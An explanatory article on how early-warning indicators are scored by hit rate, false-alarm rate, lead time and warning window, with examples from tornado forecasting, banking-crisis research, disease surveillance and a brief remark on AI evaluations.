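# Scoring early-warning indicators by lead time and false-alarm rate

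## What an early-warning indicator is and how it can fail

An early-warning indicator is a measurement that people track because they expect it to change before some harmful event. Central banks track the growth of lending because banking crises have tended to follow lending booms. Health departments track pharmacy sales and school absences, which may rise before any doctor has diagnosed the disease causing them. An indicator's value depends on its record, and weather forecasters have argued about how to score such records since the 1880s.

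A town on a river might use a gauge a few kilometres upstream, which records the height of the water every hour, to warn of floods. The height is the indicator, and a flood in the town is the target event. The town council decides to sound a siren whenever the gauge reads more than four metres. Four metres is the threshold, and an unbroken run of hours above it is an alarm. The council also needs a written rule for what counts as a flood, such as water over the roadway at the lowest bridge, to prevent disputes about whether a flood happened and when it began. Finally, it has to decide how far ahead of a flood an alarm can come and still count as a warning. If it chooses a day, the 24 hours before each flood are the warning window, and the hours outside all such windows are quiet periods.

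### The four outcomes

At any moment the siren is either sounding or silent, and afterwards the flood either came or did not. That makes four outcomes. Many textbooks illustrate them with the tornado forecasts of Sergeant John Finley, who in March 1884 began forecasting twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Finley worked from telegraphed weather reports and not from a single gauge, but the bookkeeping is the same. A teaching page from an Australian weather-research body, CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, gives the counts:

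| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 28 correct alarms | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **No alarm** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The hit rate is the share of events for which there was an alarm. Finley forecast tornadoes on 28 of the 51 occasions when they occurred, so his hit rate was 55 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which there was an alarm, which was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6 per cent. The false-alarm share is the share of alarms that were false. Finley raised 100 alarms, so the same 72 errors gave him a false-alarm share of 72 per cent. The base rate is how often the event happens, which here was 51 times in 2,803, or 1.8 per cent.

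Meteorologists usually call the two false-alarm figures the "false alarm rate" and the "false alarm ratio", and Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, cautions readers not to confuse them. Finley's two figures differ so much because there were 54 quiet periods for every tornado, so an error rate of only 2.6 per cent in those periods produced more false alarms than there were tornadoes. A reader who saw only that rate would think Finley was a cautious forecaster, but anyone relying on his tornado alarms would have found nearly three in four of them wrong.

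Finley preferred another figure, the share of all his forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6 per cent. According to Stephenson, a critic named Gilbert replied in the same year that anyone could have reached 98.2 per cent by forecasting "no tornado" every time. When an event is rare, correct forecasts that nothing will happen are easy to make, and they account for almost all of this score. This is why hits and false alarms are usually reported separately.

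An indicator can also have a high hit rate and still be a poor guide to whether a crisis is coming. In *Early Warning System*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) scored the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) as a warning of banking crises. It gave a signal before 96 per cent of them, but the chance of a crisis after a signal was only 16.8 per cent, so about five in six signals were false. The base rate was about 12 per cent, so a signal raised the estimated chance of a crisis by only about five percentage points.

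When events last for several periods, the hit rate also depends on whether it counts whole events or the periods within them. *Supervised learning using routine surveillance data improves outbreak detection*, a study of *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* infections in Germany, reports both the share of outbreaks with an alarm and the share of outbreak weeks with one. If a ten-week outbreak has an alarm in only one week, the first measure counts the outbreak as detected, while the second counts only one of its ten weeks.

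Terms vary between fields. Epidemiologists call the hit rate "sensitivity", and instead of the false-alarm share they report the share of alarms that were right, which they call the "positive predictive value". Some authors number the two errors instead of naming them, which can confuse people reading across fields because the numbering varies. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, give the number one to misses, while Stephenson gives it to false alarms.

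### How warnings fail

The most obvious failure is a miss, in which an event occurs without a prior alarm. Stephenson argues that for catastrophic events the user's losses generally depend more on the hit rate than on the false-alarm rate, since an unforecast tornado usually does more damage than a false alarm. Taken alone, this argument would favor issuing warnings on even the slightest evidence.

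False alarms can make people stop responding to correct ones. Stephenson's illustration is the boy who cried wolf, whose neighbours had stopped listening by the time a wolf came. In health departments, each alarm also takes up the time of staff who have to investigate it. In *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, guidance for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2004, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask whether a department ever failed to respond to a real outbreak because earlier false alarms had made it complacent or overworked. If so, the table would record a correct alarm even though the public was no better protected than if the indicator had missed the outbreak.

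An alarm can also be correct but come too late to use. Lead time is the time from the first correct alarm to the start of the event. It has to be longer than the required lead time, which is the time people need to notice the alarm, decide, act and have the action take effect. The required lead time may be minutes for a tornado, but it runs to years for banks. Aldasoro and colleagues count an alarm as correct if a crisis follows within three years, but they note that one could strictly exclude the final year before the crisis, because by then it is too late for major preventive steps. An indicator that gave alarms only in that final year could have a perfect hit rate under their rule and still be of little help to a bank supervisor.

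A warning system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others, so a review of only one can miss failures. The US research institute IDA reviewed the tornado-warning programme of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It found that the National Weather Service had met its goal for the false-alarm share in 9 of the 12 years since fiscal 2011, but had consistently fallen short of its goals for the hit rate and lead time.

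The four-outcome table doesn't record whether a warning came late. Glahn (2005), in a comment on how to judge tornado warnings, points out that the table holds all the information except what depends on time. He adds that for modern tornado warnings the table is also missing the count of correct silences, the occasions when nobody warned and nothing happened. Finley forecast for every region at set hours, so his correct silences are easy to count. When forecasters issue a warning only if they see danger, there is no comparable list of these occasions. The hit rate and the false-alarm share can still be calculated, since neither uses that count, but the false-alarm rate cannot.

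### What a lower threshold does

If the river town lowers its alarm threshold from four metres to three, every hour that would have triggered an alarm before still does. The hit rate therefore cannot fall, and the first alarm before a flood cannot come later. It usually comes earlier, because a slowly rising river passes three metres some hours before it passes four. But it comes no earlier in a flash flood that passes both marks within the hour. The lower threshold also adds a false alarm each time the river climbs to three and a half metres and sinks again.

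When there are few events, a small change in an indicator's threshold can change the hit rate sharply or not at all. Aldasoro and colleagues show this with the United Kingdom's credit-to-GDP gap, which is the distance, in percentage points, between the ratio of private debt to national income and its long-run trend. The gap exceeded their threshold of 9 in the three years before both British crises in their data, those of 1991 and 2007, but also at times when no crisis followed. Raising the threshold removes some of these false alarms, but above 11.5 it also misses the 2007 crisis, and the hit rate falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Lowering the threshold below 9 adds false alarms but no hits, because a threshold of 9 already detects both crises.

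Making an indicator stricter to reduce false alarms can also make it miss more events, and how many more varies a good deal between indicators. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* compares several outbreak-detection algorithms, each at two settings. On a set of 64 smaller, less clustered outbreaks, EARS C3, an established algorithm, had a hit rate of 96.9 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4.9 per cent. At a stricter setting, its false-alarm rate fell to 0.8 per cent, but its hit rate fell to 26.6 per cent. Among the outbreaks it still detected, the average delay grew by about 40 per cent. The study's own method is a statistical model that infers from case counts whether an outbreak is under way. With nearly the same tightening, the hit rate of one version fell only from 100 to 93.8 per cent.

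How early an indicator gives warning at a given false-alarm rate also depends on the response rule. Jiang, Cooper and Neill (2009), in *Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance*, added simulated influenza outbreaks to real emergency-department records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and ran the detection program SaTScan on the combined data. For the same number of false alarms, investigators would have found the outbreaks sooner by waiting until the score had passed the threshold on two consecutive days than by reacting on the first day. Waiting delays the response by a day, but it also discards isolated spikes, so the threshold can be set lower without adding false alarms.

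So the trade-off is strict only for a given indicator under a given rule. Whoever sets the threshold still has to weigh misses against false alarms, for instance with the noise-to-signal ratio, the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate.

### Forecasting an event and detecting one

Much of the current practice of scoring indicators grew out of late-1990s research on financial crises. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1997) proposed monitoring a set of economic series, each with its own threshold, and treating any crossing as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. They set the thresholds to balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of many missed crises. Edison tested and extended the system in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*. The system did fairly well at anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and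 1998 but showed several weaknesses. Economists have since applied the approach widely to banking crises, and the BIS has regularly published indicators of this kind.

Public-health researchers developed similar scores for automated outbreak detection, in which software scans health records for unusual counts. Buehler and colleagues attribute the growth of these systems to the threat of terrorism and the increasing supply of electronic health data.

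Both fields count hits and false alarms, but they define them by different timing. A crisis indicator's alarm has to come before the event starts, and a longer lead time is better up to a point. An outbreak detector looks for an event that has already begun, so it is scored by detection delay, the time from the start of the outbreak to the alarm. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* treats the first day of the outbreak as the ideal time for the first alarm and counts every earlier alarm as false. Under the rule of Kaminsky and colleagues, an alarm in the month before a currency crisis is a success. Because the same early alarm can be a hit in one field and an error in the other, an economist can't interpret a false-alarm rate from epidemiology without knowing which convention produced it.

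Indicators are used to forecast events in medicine as well as in finance, not only to detect events already under way. *Alarm Variables for Dengue Outbreaks* tests how well weather and disease measurements predict outbreaks that have not yet started. A study of Brazil, *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, links a warning to an outbreak if it came during the outbreak or within four weeks of it, so its linked warnings can include both forecasts and detections. Whether a warning is a forecast or a detection depends largely on the event chosen as the target. For example, a cluster of early cases appears after infection has begun to spread but before hospitals fill.

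### When the event has never happened

Researchers and companies now offer measurements of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as scores on tests of dangerous skills, as early warnings of harms that have not occurred, including the loss of human control over an AI system. Because the harm has not occurred, the "Tornado" column of Finley's table would contain only zeros for such a metric. With no correct alarms and no misses, the hit rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Any alarm whose warning window has closed counts as false, however good the reasoning behind it, and a metric that never gave an alarm would be 100 per cent accurate.

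Surveillance for bioterrorism is in nearly the same position. Buehler and colleagues accept that while attacks remain extremely unlikely, the share of signals that are real attacks will stay near zero. They propose judging the systems on outbreaks that do occur, such as seasonal influenza. It is much less clear whether AI has any equivalent of seasonal influenza, close enough to the feared event for success on one to count as evidence about the other.

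## Defining the event, the warning window and the false alarm

Anyone filling in a table like Finley's must first decide when each event began, how far ahead of it an alarm may come, and whether to count months, alarms or events. Two teams that decide differently can report quite different scores for the same indicator over the same years.

### Dating the event

Banking crises are harder to date than tornadoes. BSI Economics' *Timeline of episodes of systemic financial stress in Europe* points out that experts use different and sometimes subjective criteria and do not always agree on which episodes were crises at all.

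The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, needed a written rule for identifying crises when it advised national authorities on the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks build up this extra capital during credit booms to absorb later losses. *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer* (Detken, Weeken and colleagues, 2014) started from a list of crises compiled by the research heads of Europe's central banks. Under the list's rule, a banking crisis requires either significant signs of distress, meaning bank runs or heavy losses, or significant public intervention to deal with such losses or prevent them. Losses are heavy enough if non-performing loans, on which borrowers have fallen behind, exceed 20 per cent, or if banks holding at least 20 per cent of the system's assets close.

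Words such as "significant" require judgement, and crisis lists differ in how much they rely on it. The ESRB's *European financial crises database* (2023) combines an index of financial stress with the views of national and European authorities. Duprey and colleagues, whose method BSI Economics describes, rely more on a formula. They calculate a stress index for each European country, starting in 1964 at the earliest, and identify periods of high stress with the kind of statistical model economists use to date recessions. From these periods they select the systemic crises, in which the markets and the wider economy are under stress at the same time.

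A formula based on an index gives the same dates whoever applies it. But if the index includes share prices, an indicator based on share prices will partly be predicting itself, so it is safer to keep the indicator out of the formula. Another approach is to record the components of a crisis separately, so that users can apply their own definitions. Baron and Dieckelmann (2019), in *Historical Banking Crises*, criticise the existing chronologies and offer a database of bank failures, creditor panics and policy responses in 47 countries since 1870.

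### Leaving episodes out

Detken and colleagues amended the central banks' list because they wanted indicators that could guide a buffer against home-grown credit booms. They asked the members of their expert group to remove any crisis that was not systemic or had no link to a domestic credit or financial cycle. The members also added "would-be" crises, periods in which such a cycle could well have ended in a systemic crisis if policy or some outside event had not dampened it. The amended list has 33 episodes in the 28 EU countries between 1970 and 2012. Eight came before the indicator data began, so the scores use the other 25.

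Aldasoro and colleagues likewise exclude crises imported from abroad, among which they count the Swiss crisis of 2008. The argument for this is that a measure of domestic credit cannot reasonably warn a country about trouble that starts elsewhere. But a bank supervisor needs warning of both kinds of crisis, and a hit rate calculated only on home-grown ones may overstate how often a warning will come. The exclusion can also be circular. An expert who decides years later whether a crisis was home-grown will naturally look at whether credit had boomed beforehand. Crises without a boom are then dropped from the list, which reduces the credit indicator's count of misses.

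Leaving a crisis off the list can also count against an indicator. *Predicting vulnerabilities in the EU banking sector* (Behn, Detken and colleagues, 2016) used the central banks' list without the expert group's amendments. That list dates a crisis in Austria to the last quarter of 2008, while the amended list has no Austrian crisis. An alarm in Austria in 2006 would be a hit in one study and a false alarm in the other, even though Carsten Detken worked on both.

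It is not clear how much the choice of crisis list matters in general. When Behn and colleagues re-estimated their main model on two other widely used lists, the results were broadly similar. But Kalatie, Laakkonen and Tölö (2015) of the Bank of Finland tested 50 indicators in *Indicators used in setting the countercyclical capital buffer* and found that many did consistently better, or consistently worse, when they switched lists. They took this as a sign that the expert group's amendments affect the scores. Both findings may be right. The model of Behn and colleagues combines several indicators, so its overall performance could stay about the same if a change of list helps some indicators and harms others.

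Researchers also have to decide how to treat the crisis itself and its aftermath. Behn and colleagues found that the credit-to-GDP gap usually keeps rising into a crisis and starts to fall only about a year after the onset. Alarms in those quarters come too late to be useful warnings, but they would count as false if the quarters were classed as quiet. Behn and colleagues therefore omit the crisis and the six quarters after it. Detken and colleagues omit the crisis but treat any alarm after its end as false.

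The end of a crisis also needs a rule. According to the Open Risk Manual's *European Financial Crises Database*, entries in the ESRB's database have one date for the end of crisis management and another for the system's return to "normal". Aldasoro and colleagues exclude the post-crisis periods that Lo Duca, Koban and colleagues identified for that database in *A new database for financial crises in European countries*.

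### Alarms that come too early or too late

Kaminsky and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if a currency crisis followed within 24 months, while another study allowed only six, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*. For banking crises, Aldasoro and colleagues use the 12 quarters before the onset. Detken and colleagues use a window from five years to one year before a crisis, Kalatie and colleagues use three years to one year, and Behn and colleagues use 12 quarters to seven quarters.

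The European windows close before the crisis starts because the buffer takes time to work. Banks normally get a year's notice to build it up. The authority also needs time to decide, and its data are one or two quarters old.

An alarm can also come too early. Most economies will eventually have another banking crisis, so with a long enough window almost any alarm would come true, even one set off by chance. Behn and colleagues warn that the link between an indicator's movements and the crisis weakens as the window reaches further back. Early alarms are harder to act on. Detken and colleagues point out that with their window, policy-makers who see an alarm cannot tell whether it means a crisis in five years or in one. If they tighten at once, they may restrict lending for years before anything happens and lose support for the policy in the meantime.

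The rules also differ in how they treat the quarters between the end of the window and the crisis. Detken and colleagues drop these quarters, so an alarm during them counts neither for nor against the indicator. Behn and colleagues treat them as quiet, so an alarm three months before a crisis counts as false. The table shows the result of applying four of the rules to a single alarm.

| Alarm comes | Kaminsky and colleagues (currency crises) | Aldasoro and colleagues | Detken and colleagues | Behn and colleagues |
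|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | False | False | Hit | False |
| 2½ years before | False | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| 18 months before | Hit | Hit | Hit | False |
| 3 months before | Hit | Hit | Not counted | False |

A strict window can count a useful alarm as false. Behn and colleagues report that their main model gave warning of the 2007 and 2008 crises in most countries by late 2004 or early 2005, which they reasonably say would have left regulators enough time to activate the buffer. But for a crisis that began in 2008, a warning in late 2004 comes more than 12 quarters ahead, so they score it as false.

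They also tested how much their results depended on the window, using a measure called relative usefulness, the share of a perfect model's benefit that the real model achieves. The model did best with the original window of 12 to 7 quarters and next best with a window of 12 quarters to 1. It did markedly worse when the window covered only the last 6 quarters or the span from 20 quarters to 13. In that earliest window, the estimated effects of domestic and global credit growth changed sign, which shows that an indicator that is informative two or three years ahead can be misleading four years ahead.

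### One record, three windows

A small invented record shows the exact effect of the window. An event starts in month 50. The indicator gives one alarm in months 20 to 22 and another in months 41 to 46. Months 1 to 49 count towards the score.

With a 12-month window, an alarm is correct if it falls in months 38 to 49. The later alarm covers six of those 12 months, so the hit rate is 6/12, or 50 per cent. The remaining 37 months are quiet, and the earlier alarm covers three of them, so the false-alarm rate is 3/37, or about 8 per cent. Dividing 3/37 by 6/12 gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.16.

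A 24-month window opens in month 26. It contains the same six months of alarm but is twice as long, so the hit rate halves to 6/24. The alarm in months 20 to 22 still lies outside it, and only 25 quiet months remain, so the false-alarm rate rises to 3/25. The ratio of the false-alarm rate to the hit rate is now 0.48, three times as high as before.

A 36-month window opens in month 14 and includes both alarms. The hit rate is 9/36, again 25 per cent. None of the 13 quiet months has an alarm, so the false-alarm rate and the ratio are both zero.

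| Window | Hit rate, by month | False-alarm rate, by month | Noise-to-signal ratio | Events with an alarm | False alarms, by episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6/12 | 3/37 | 0.16 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 24 months | 6/24 | 3/25 | 0.48 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 36 months | 9/36 | 0/13 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

The indicator gave the same alarms in all three cases. The 36-month window produces a perfect ratio of zero, even though the indicator gave no alarm in 27 of the 36 months when one would have been correct. That window also covers 73 per cent of the months in the record, so an alarm in a month picked at random would be correct nearly three times in four. The window also changes the lead time, because the first correct alarm comes in month 41 with the two shorter windows, nine months before the event, and in month 20 with the longest, 30 months before it.

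It is best to fix the window before computing anything, and to base it on the required lead time, because moving the window can improve a score without improving the indicator. The European researchers used the legal notice period for the buffer to determine when an alarm becomes too late. They chose the other end of the window by judgement, putting it anywhere from three to five years.

### Months, alarms or events

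The last two columns of the table count in different units. With the 12-month window, the indicator gave an alarm before the only event, so its hit rate is 100 per cent by event but 50 per cent by month. The false-alarm share is worse by alarm than by month, because one of the two alarms was false (a half), compared with three of the nine months of alarm (a third).

The best unit for a user depends largely on the burden an alarm imposes. If each new alarm sets off one investigation, the investigators' workload depends on the number of separate alarms. If banks have to hold extra capital for as long as the alarm lasts, a three-year false alarm does more harm than a three-month one, and counting by period captures this difference.

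Counting alarms as episodes also has a weakness, because an indicator that flickers on and off before an event can score better than a steady one. Suppose the indicator in the example had dipped below its threshold in month 43. The run from month 41 to month 46 would then count as two correct alarms, and the false-alarm share would fall from a half to a third, even though the monthly hit rate would drop from 6/12 to 5/12. A rule that joins alarms separated by only a short gap prevents this, but someone has to choose the length of the gap.

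Some studies count hits and false alarms in different units. In their British example, Aldasoro and colleagues count hits by crisis but false alarms as a share of all normal periods, while Detken and colleagues count both by quarter. With a 12-month window, mixing units this way would lower the invented record's noise-to-signal ratio from 0.16 to 0.08. A reader who compares published ratios without checking the units could easily prefer the worse indicator.

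The difference can be large in real data. Burkom, Elbert and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tested outbreak-detection algorithms on nearly 19 years of dengue reports from the Philippine province of Cebu (*Analytic Biosurveillance Methods for Resource-Limited Settings*, 2014). One of the best algorithms for daily data gave an alarm before the peak in 98 per cent of outbreaks but was in alarm on only 45 per cent of outbreak days. Few researchers publish the daily figure, because it tends to be low. Burkom and colleagues included it because health workers who are short of time often wait for several alarms before they investigate, so an algorithm that gives only one may get no response.

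### Alarms that nobody checked

In the invented record, we know that no event followed the alarm of months 20 to 22 until month 50. Disease surveillance rarely offers such certainty. An unusual rise in fever cases may come from a small outbreak, a clinic sending in several days' reports at once, or a change in how doctors code a diagnosis. Health departments leave many alarms uninvestigated, so nobody finds out which it was. Burkom and colleagues therefore use "background alarm" for what others call a "false alarm", meaning only that the alarm came outside any known outbreak.

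Because the Cebu data did not come with exact outbreak dates, Burkom and colleagues chose 96 outbreak intervals by inspecting weekly plots of the case counts, and they acknowledge that this leaves room for bias. If they overlooked a real outbreak, any alarm during it was counted as false, and they note that the share of correct alarms may therefore be too low. An overlooked outbreak can also make an algorithm look better than it is, because failing to raise an alarm was counted as correct instead of as a miss. The algorithms monitored the same counts that the researchers had inspected, so the outbreaks on the list were probably the easiest to detect.

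To get around this, Burkom and colleagues also generated artificial case counts and added one outbreak to each two-year series. They then knew the day on which each outbreak started, peaked and ended, so they could correctly count any alarm outside the outbreak as false. In the sparsest series, which averaged one case every two days, more than eight in ten alarms were false even with the best algorithms. They say that someone still has to show that the results carry over to real data.

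Crisis researchers have a similar difficulty, though their events are much harder to overlook. Behn and colleagues say they are trying to predict vulnerable states, in which a suitable trigger could start a banking crisis, rather than the crises themselves. But they can recognise a vulnerable state only by the crisis that followed it. If the trigger never came, or if the authorities acted on the alarm and prevented the crisis, the data show no crisis and the alarm counts as false. Detken and colleagues try to correct for this with "would-be" crises, but these depend on experts' views of how dangerous a past credit cycle was. An expert who looks for danger in credit growth will tend to find it where a credit indicator had already given an alarm.

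## Setting an alarm threshold with noise-to-signal ratios and loss functions

After dating the events and choosing a warning window, researchers can try different thresholds on the past record and keep the one that scores best. The best threshold depends on how the score weighs missed crises against false alarms. Kaminsky and colleagues used a score that gives missed crises very little weight, and economists at the BIS and the European Central Bank later proposed ways to correct this.

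### The signals method

Kaminsky and colleagues applied their 24-month window to data from 1970 to 1995 on 20 countries, including Mexico, Thailand, Turkey and Sweden. The data contained 72 currency crises. According to Berg and Pattillo's *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), the method counted a crisis when an index combining monthly falls in the exchange rate and monthly losses of foreign reserves rose more than three standard deviations above its average. The 15 candidate indicators were monthly series that theory linked to crises. Most were year-on-year changes, such as export growth.

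The first step is to express each indicator as a percentile of its own country's history, because a fall in exports that is routine in one country may be exceptional in another. In Edison's example, the threshold is the lowest tenth of each country's record. Export growth then sets off an alarm below −0.8 per cent in Korea, −4.5 per cent in Thailand and −6.5 per cent in Mexico. The thresholds for reserves differ more, with an alarm at a loss of 9.2 per cent in Thailand but 49.5 per cent in Mexico. But percentile thresholds put every country in alarm for the same share of months, so a country that never has a crisis will have false alarms.

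The second step is to try a grid of thresholds. Edison tried those that put between 10 and 20 per cent of each country's months in alarm. Each threshold sorts the months of all the countries into the four outcomes of Finley's table. Let A be the months of correct alarm, B the months of false alarm, C the months inside a warning window without an alarm, and D the quiet months without one. The noise-to-signal ratio is then

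noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, both counted by month. A perfect indicator scores 0, and one that gives alarms at random scores about 1. The last step is to keep the percentile with the lowest ratio and apply it to every country.

The table gives the original results for seven of the indicators, as Edison reprints them.

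| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Share of crises with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, compared with its trend | 0.19 | 57% |
| Exports | 0.42 | 85% |
| Share prices | 0.47 | 64% |
| Broad money relative to reserves | 0.48 | 80% |
| Output | 0.52 | 77% |
| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 89% |
| Lending rate relative to deposit rate | 1.69 | 67% |

The real exchange rate, the price of a country's currency adjusted for inflation at home and abroad, had by far the lowest ratio. Its alarms came when the currency was unusually expensive, and 67 per cent of them were correct. This result has held up well. Edison's rerun gave a ratio of 0.22, Berg and Pattillo found 0.25 with 23 countries, and Reinhart and colleagues 0.22 with 25 countries and 87 crises. The weaker indicators were less stable. Berg and Pattillo found only eight informative indicators, four fewer than the original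 study.

Kaminsky later combined the indicators into one index by adding up those in alarm, each weighted by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. With the figures in the table, an alarm from the real exchange rate would add 5.3 to the index and one from exports only 2.4. Any fault in the ratio therefore carries over into the index. Berg and Pattillo tested the index on the crises of 1997 and found it better than guesswork, but unreliable.

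### Why the lowest ratio favours rare alarms

The fault is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

noise-to-signal ratio = (B / A) × [(A + C) / (B + D)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is B/A, the number of false alarms for each correct one, multiplied by the ratio of months inside warning windows to quiet months. The crisis dates and the window determine both month counts, so moving the threshold changes only B/A. Choosing the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio is therefore the same as choosing the one with the lowest share of false alarms among all alarms. A threshold that misses nine-tenths of the pre-crisis months can still have the lowest ratio if nearly all of its few alarms are correct.

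Suppose an indicator has a record of 300 months, with 60 inside warning windows and 240 quiet. The table shows five possible thresholds, from strictest to loosest.

| Share of months in alarm | Correct alarms (of 60) | False alarms (of 240) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 18 | 12 | 30% | 5% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 30 | 30 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
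| 40% | 45 | 75 | 75% | 31.3% | 0.42 |
| 60% | 54 | 126 | 90% | 52.5% | 0.58 |

The noise-to-signal ratio falls each time the threshold becomes stricter. The strictest threshold has a perfect ratio of zero, although it gives no alarm in 57 of the 60 months when it should.

In practice the grid keeps the search from going that far. But in Edison's rerun, 9 of the 14 indicators had their lowest ratio at the 10 per cent limit, as did 12 of the 21 in a larger study of 28 countries. The thresholds therefore depend heavily on where the researcher set that limit.

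The limit also caps the hit rate. Edison points out that a country with 300 months of data can have at most 30 months of alarm at the 10 per cent threshold. If it had four crises, an alarm would be correct in 96 months, so even a flawless indicator could cover only 31 per cent of them. Mexico comes close to this case. All 31 months in which its real exchange rate was past the threshold fell inside a warning window, which gives a noise-to-signal ratio of zero, but they make up well under half of the months in its four windows.

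An indicator with a low ratio can miss whole crises as well as months. In Edison's larger study, the real exchange rate ranked first of 21 indicators by its ratio but fifteenth by the share of crises with at least one alarm, at 44 per cent. Long periods of overvaluation before several crises produced many correct months of alarm, but many other crises had no alarm at all. For banking crises, Reinhart and colleagues also rank the real exchange rate first, with a ratio of 0.35, although it gave an alarm before only 52 per cent of them. Output had a worse ratio, 0.54, but gave an alarm before 90 per cent.

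Ranking indicators by the share of crises with an alarm would be no better. In the original results, the lending rate relative to the deposit rate gave an alarm before 67 per cent of crises, more than the real exchange rate did. But its noise-to-signal ratio was 1.69, so it was in alarm more often in quiet months than before crises. Its threshold put a fifth of all months in alarm, and a 24-month window will often contain an alarm month by chance.

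### Requiring two-thirds of crises

Aldasoro and colleagues keep the noise-to-signal ratio but consider only thresholds that catch at least two-thirds of crises, a rule Borio and Drehmann used at the BIS in 2009. In the invented record, this rule excludes the three strictest thresholds and selects the one with 40 per cent of months in alarm.

The 2018 results for four indicators are below. The debt service ratio is the share of income that goes on interest and repayments, measured against the country's own average over the previous 20 years. The thresholds are in percentage points and are the same for every country, without conversion to percentiles.

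| Indicator | Threshold | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household debt service ratio | 1.4 | 68.4% | 0.187 | 19 |
| Total debt service ratio | 1.8 | 67.9% | 0.224 | 28 |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 9.0 | 80.0% | 0.257 | 30 |
| Growth of cross-border claims relative to GDP | 34.0 | 72.4% | 0.273 | 29 |

The two debt service ratios caught as few crises as the rule allows. The household ratio caught 13 of 19, and the total ratio caught 19 of 28. Catching one fewer would have lowered these shares to 63 and 64 per cent, below the minimum. Without the minimum, the search would probably have chosen stricter thresholds that missed more crises.

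With only two British crises to catch, a rule that requires the credit-to-GDP gap to catch two-thirds of crises in effect requires it to catch both. On British data alone, the best threshold would be about 11.5, the highest that still catches the crisis of 2007. The threshold of 9 is based on all the countries together and produces some extra false alarms for the United Kingdom. Aldasoro and colleagues accept this because no single country has had enough crises to set its own threshold with any confidence. The British threshold of 11.5, for example, would depend on the height of the gap before one crisis.

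The two-thirds figure is a judgement. Aldasoro and colleagues say they would ideally use policy-makers' own trade-off between misses and false alarms, but there is too little experience to estimate the costs. They also publish a second set of thresholds that catch at least 90 per cent of crises. This lowers the threshold for the credit-to-GDP gap from 9 to 4, and for the household debt service ratio from 1.4 to 0.6. Japan's credit gap was 7.6 in June 2017, high enough to trigger an alarm under the second threshold but not the first. Aldasoro and colleagues also warn that a slight change in method can move the best threshold by a few percentage points, so it matters little whether a country is just above or just below the line.

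Above the minimum, the rule still gives no credit for catching a larger share of crises. It ranks the household debt service ratio ahead of the credit-to-GDP gap, which catches more crises but has a higher noise-to-signal ratio. Part of the gap's higher noise-to-signal ratio comes from alarms five to seven years before a crisis, which count as false even though Aldasoro and colleagues argue that they correctly identified a build-up of risk.

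Adding a second condition can reduce false alarms while still catching the minimum share of crises. Aldasoro and colleagues also tested a rule that signals only if property prices had been more than 11 per cent above trend at some point in the previous three years. The noise-to-signal ratio fell to 0.121 for the household debt service ratio and 0.209 for the credit gap, and both indicators still caught just over 68 per cent of crises. Their thresholds could also be lowered, to 0.5 and 4 respectively, because the property condition screens out many of the false alarms that a lower threshold would add.

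### Giving misses an explicit weight

Another solution is to ask decision-makers how much they mind each kind of error. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, tested 89 indicators in 18 OECD countries as warnings of booms in share and property prices that end in long slumps. They published a later version as *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles* (2011). They score each threshold by a loss function, which adds up the two kinds of error:

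loss = θ × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

The weight θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, missing a tenth of the pre-crisis periods is as bad as raising false alarms in a tenth of the quiet ones. A higher θ gives misses more weight. The next table applies the formula to the invented record.

| Share of months in alarm | Loss at θ = 0.3 | Loss at θ = 0.5 | Loss at θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
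| 1% | 0.285 | 0.475 | 0.665 |
| 10% | 0.245 | 0.375 | 0.505 |
| 20% | **0.238** | 0.313 | 0.388 |
| 40% | 0.294 | **0.281** | 0.269 |
| 60% | 0.398 | 0.313 | **0.228** |

The best threshold, in bold, loosens as the weight on misses rises. The strictest threshold had a perfect noise-to-signal ratio, but it is never the best and ranks last at two of the three weights.

An indicator is worth having only if its loss is lower than a decision-maker could achieve without it. Never giving an alarm misses every event and produces a loss of θ, while always giving one produces a loss of 1 − θ. Alessi and Detken therefore define an indicator's usefulness as the smaller of these two numbers minus its loss. At its best thresholds, the invented indicator has a usefulness of 0.22 at equal weights, but only 0.06 when θ is 0.3 and 0.07 when it is 0.7. Someone who cares mostly about one kind of error can already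 avoid it by always or never giving the alarm, so an indicator can do little to reduce their loss further.

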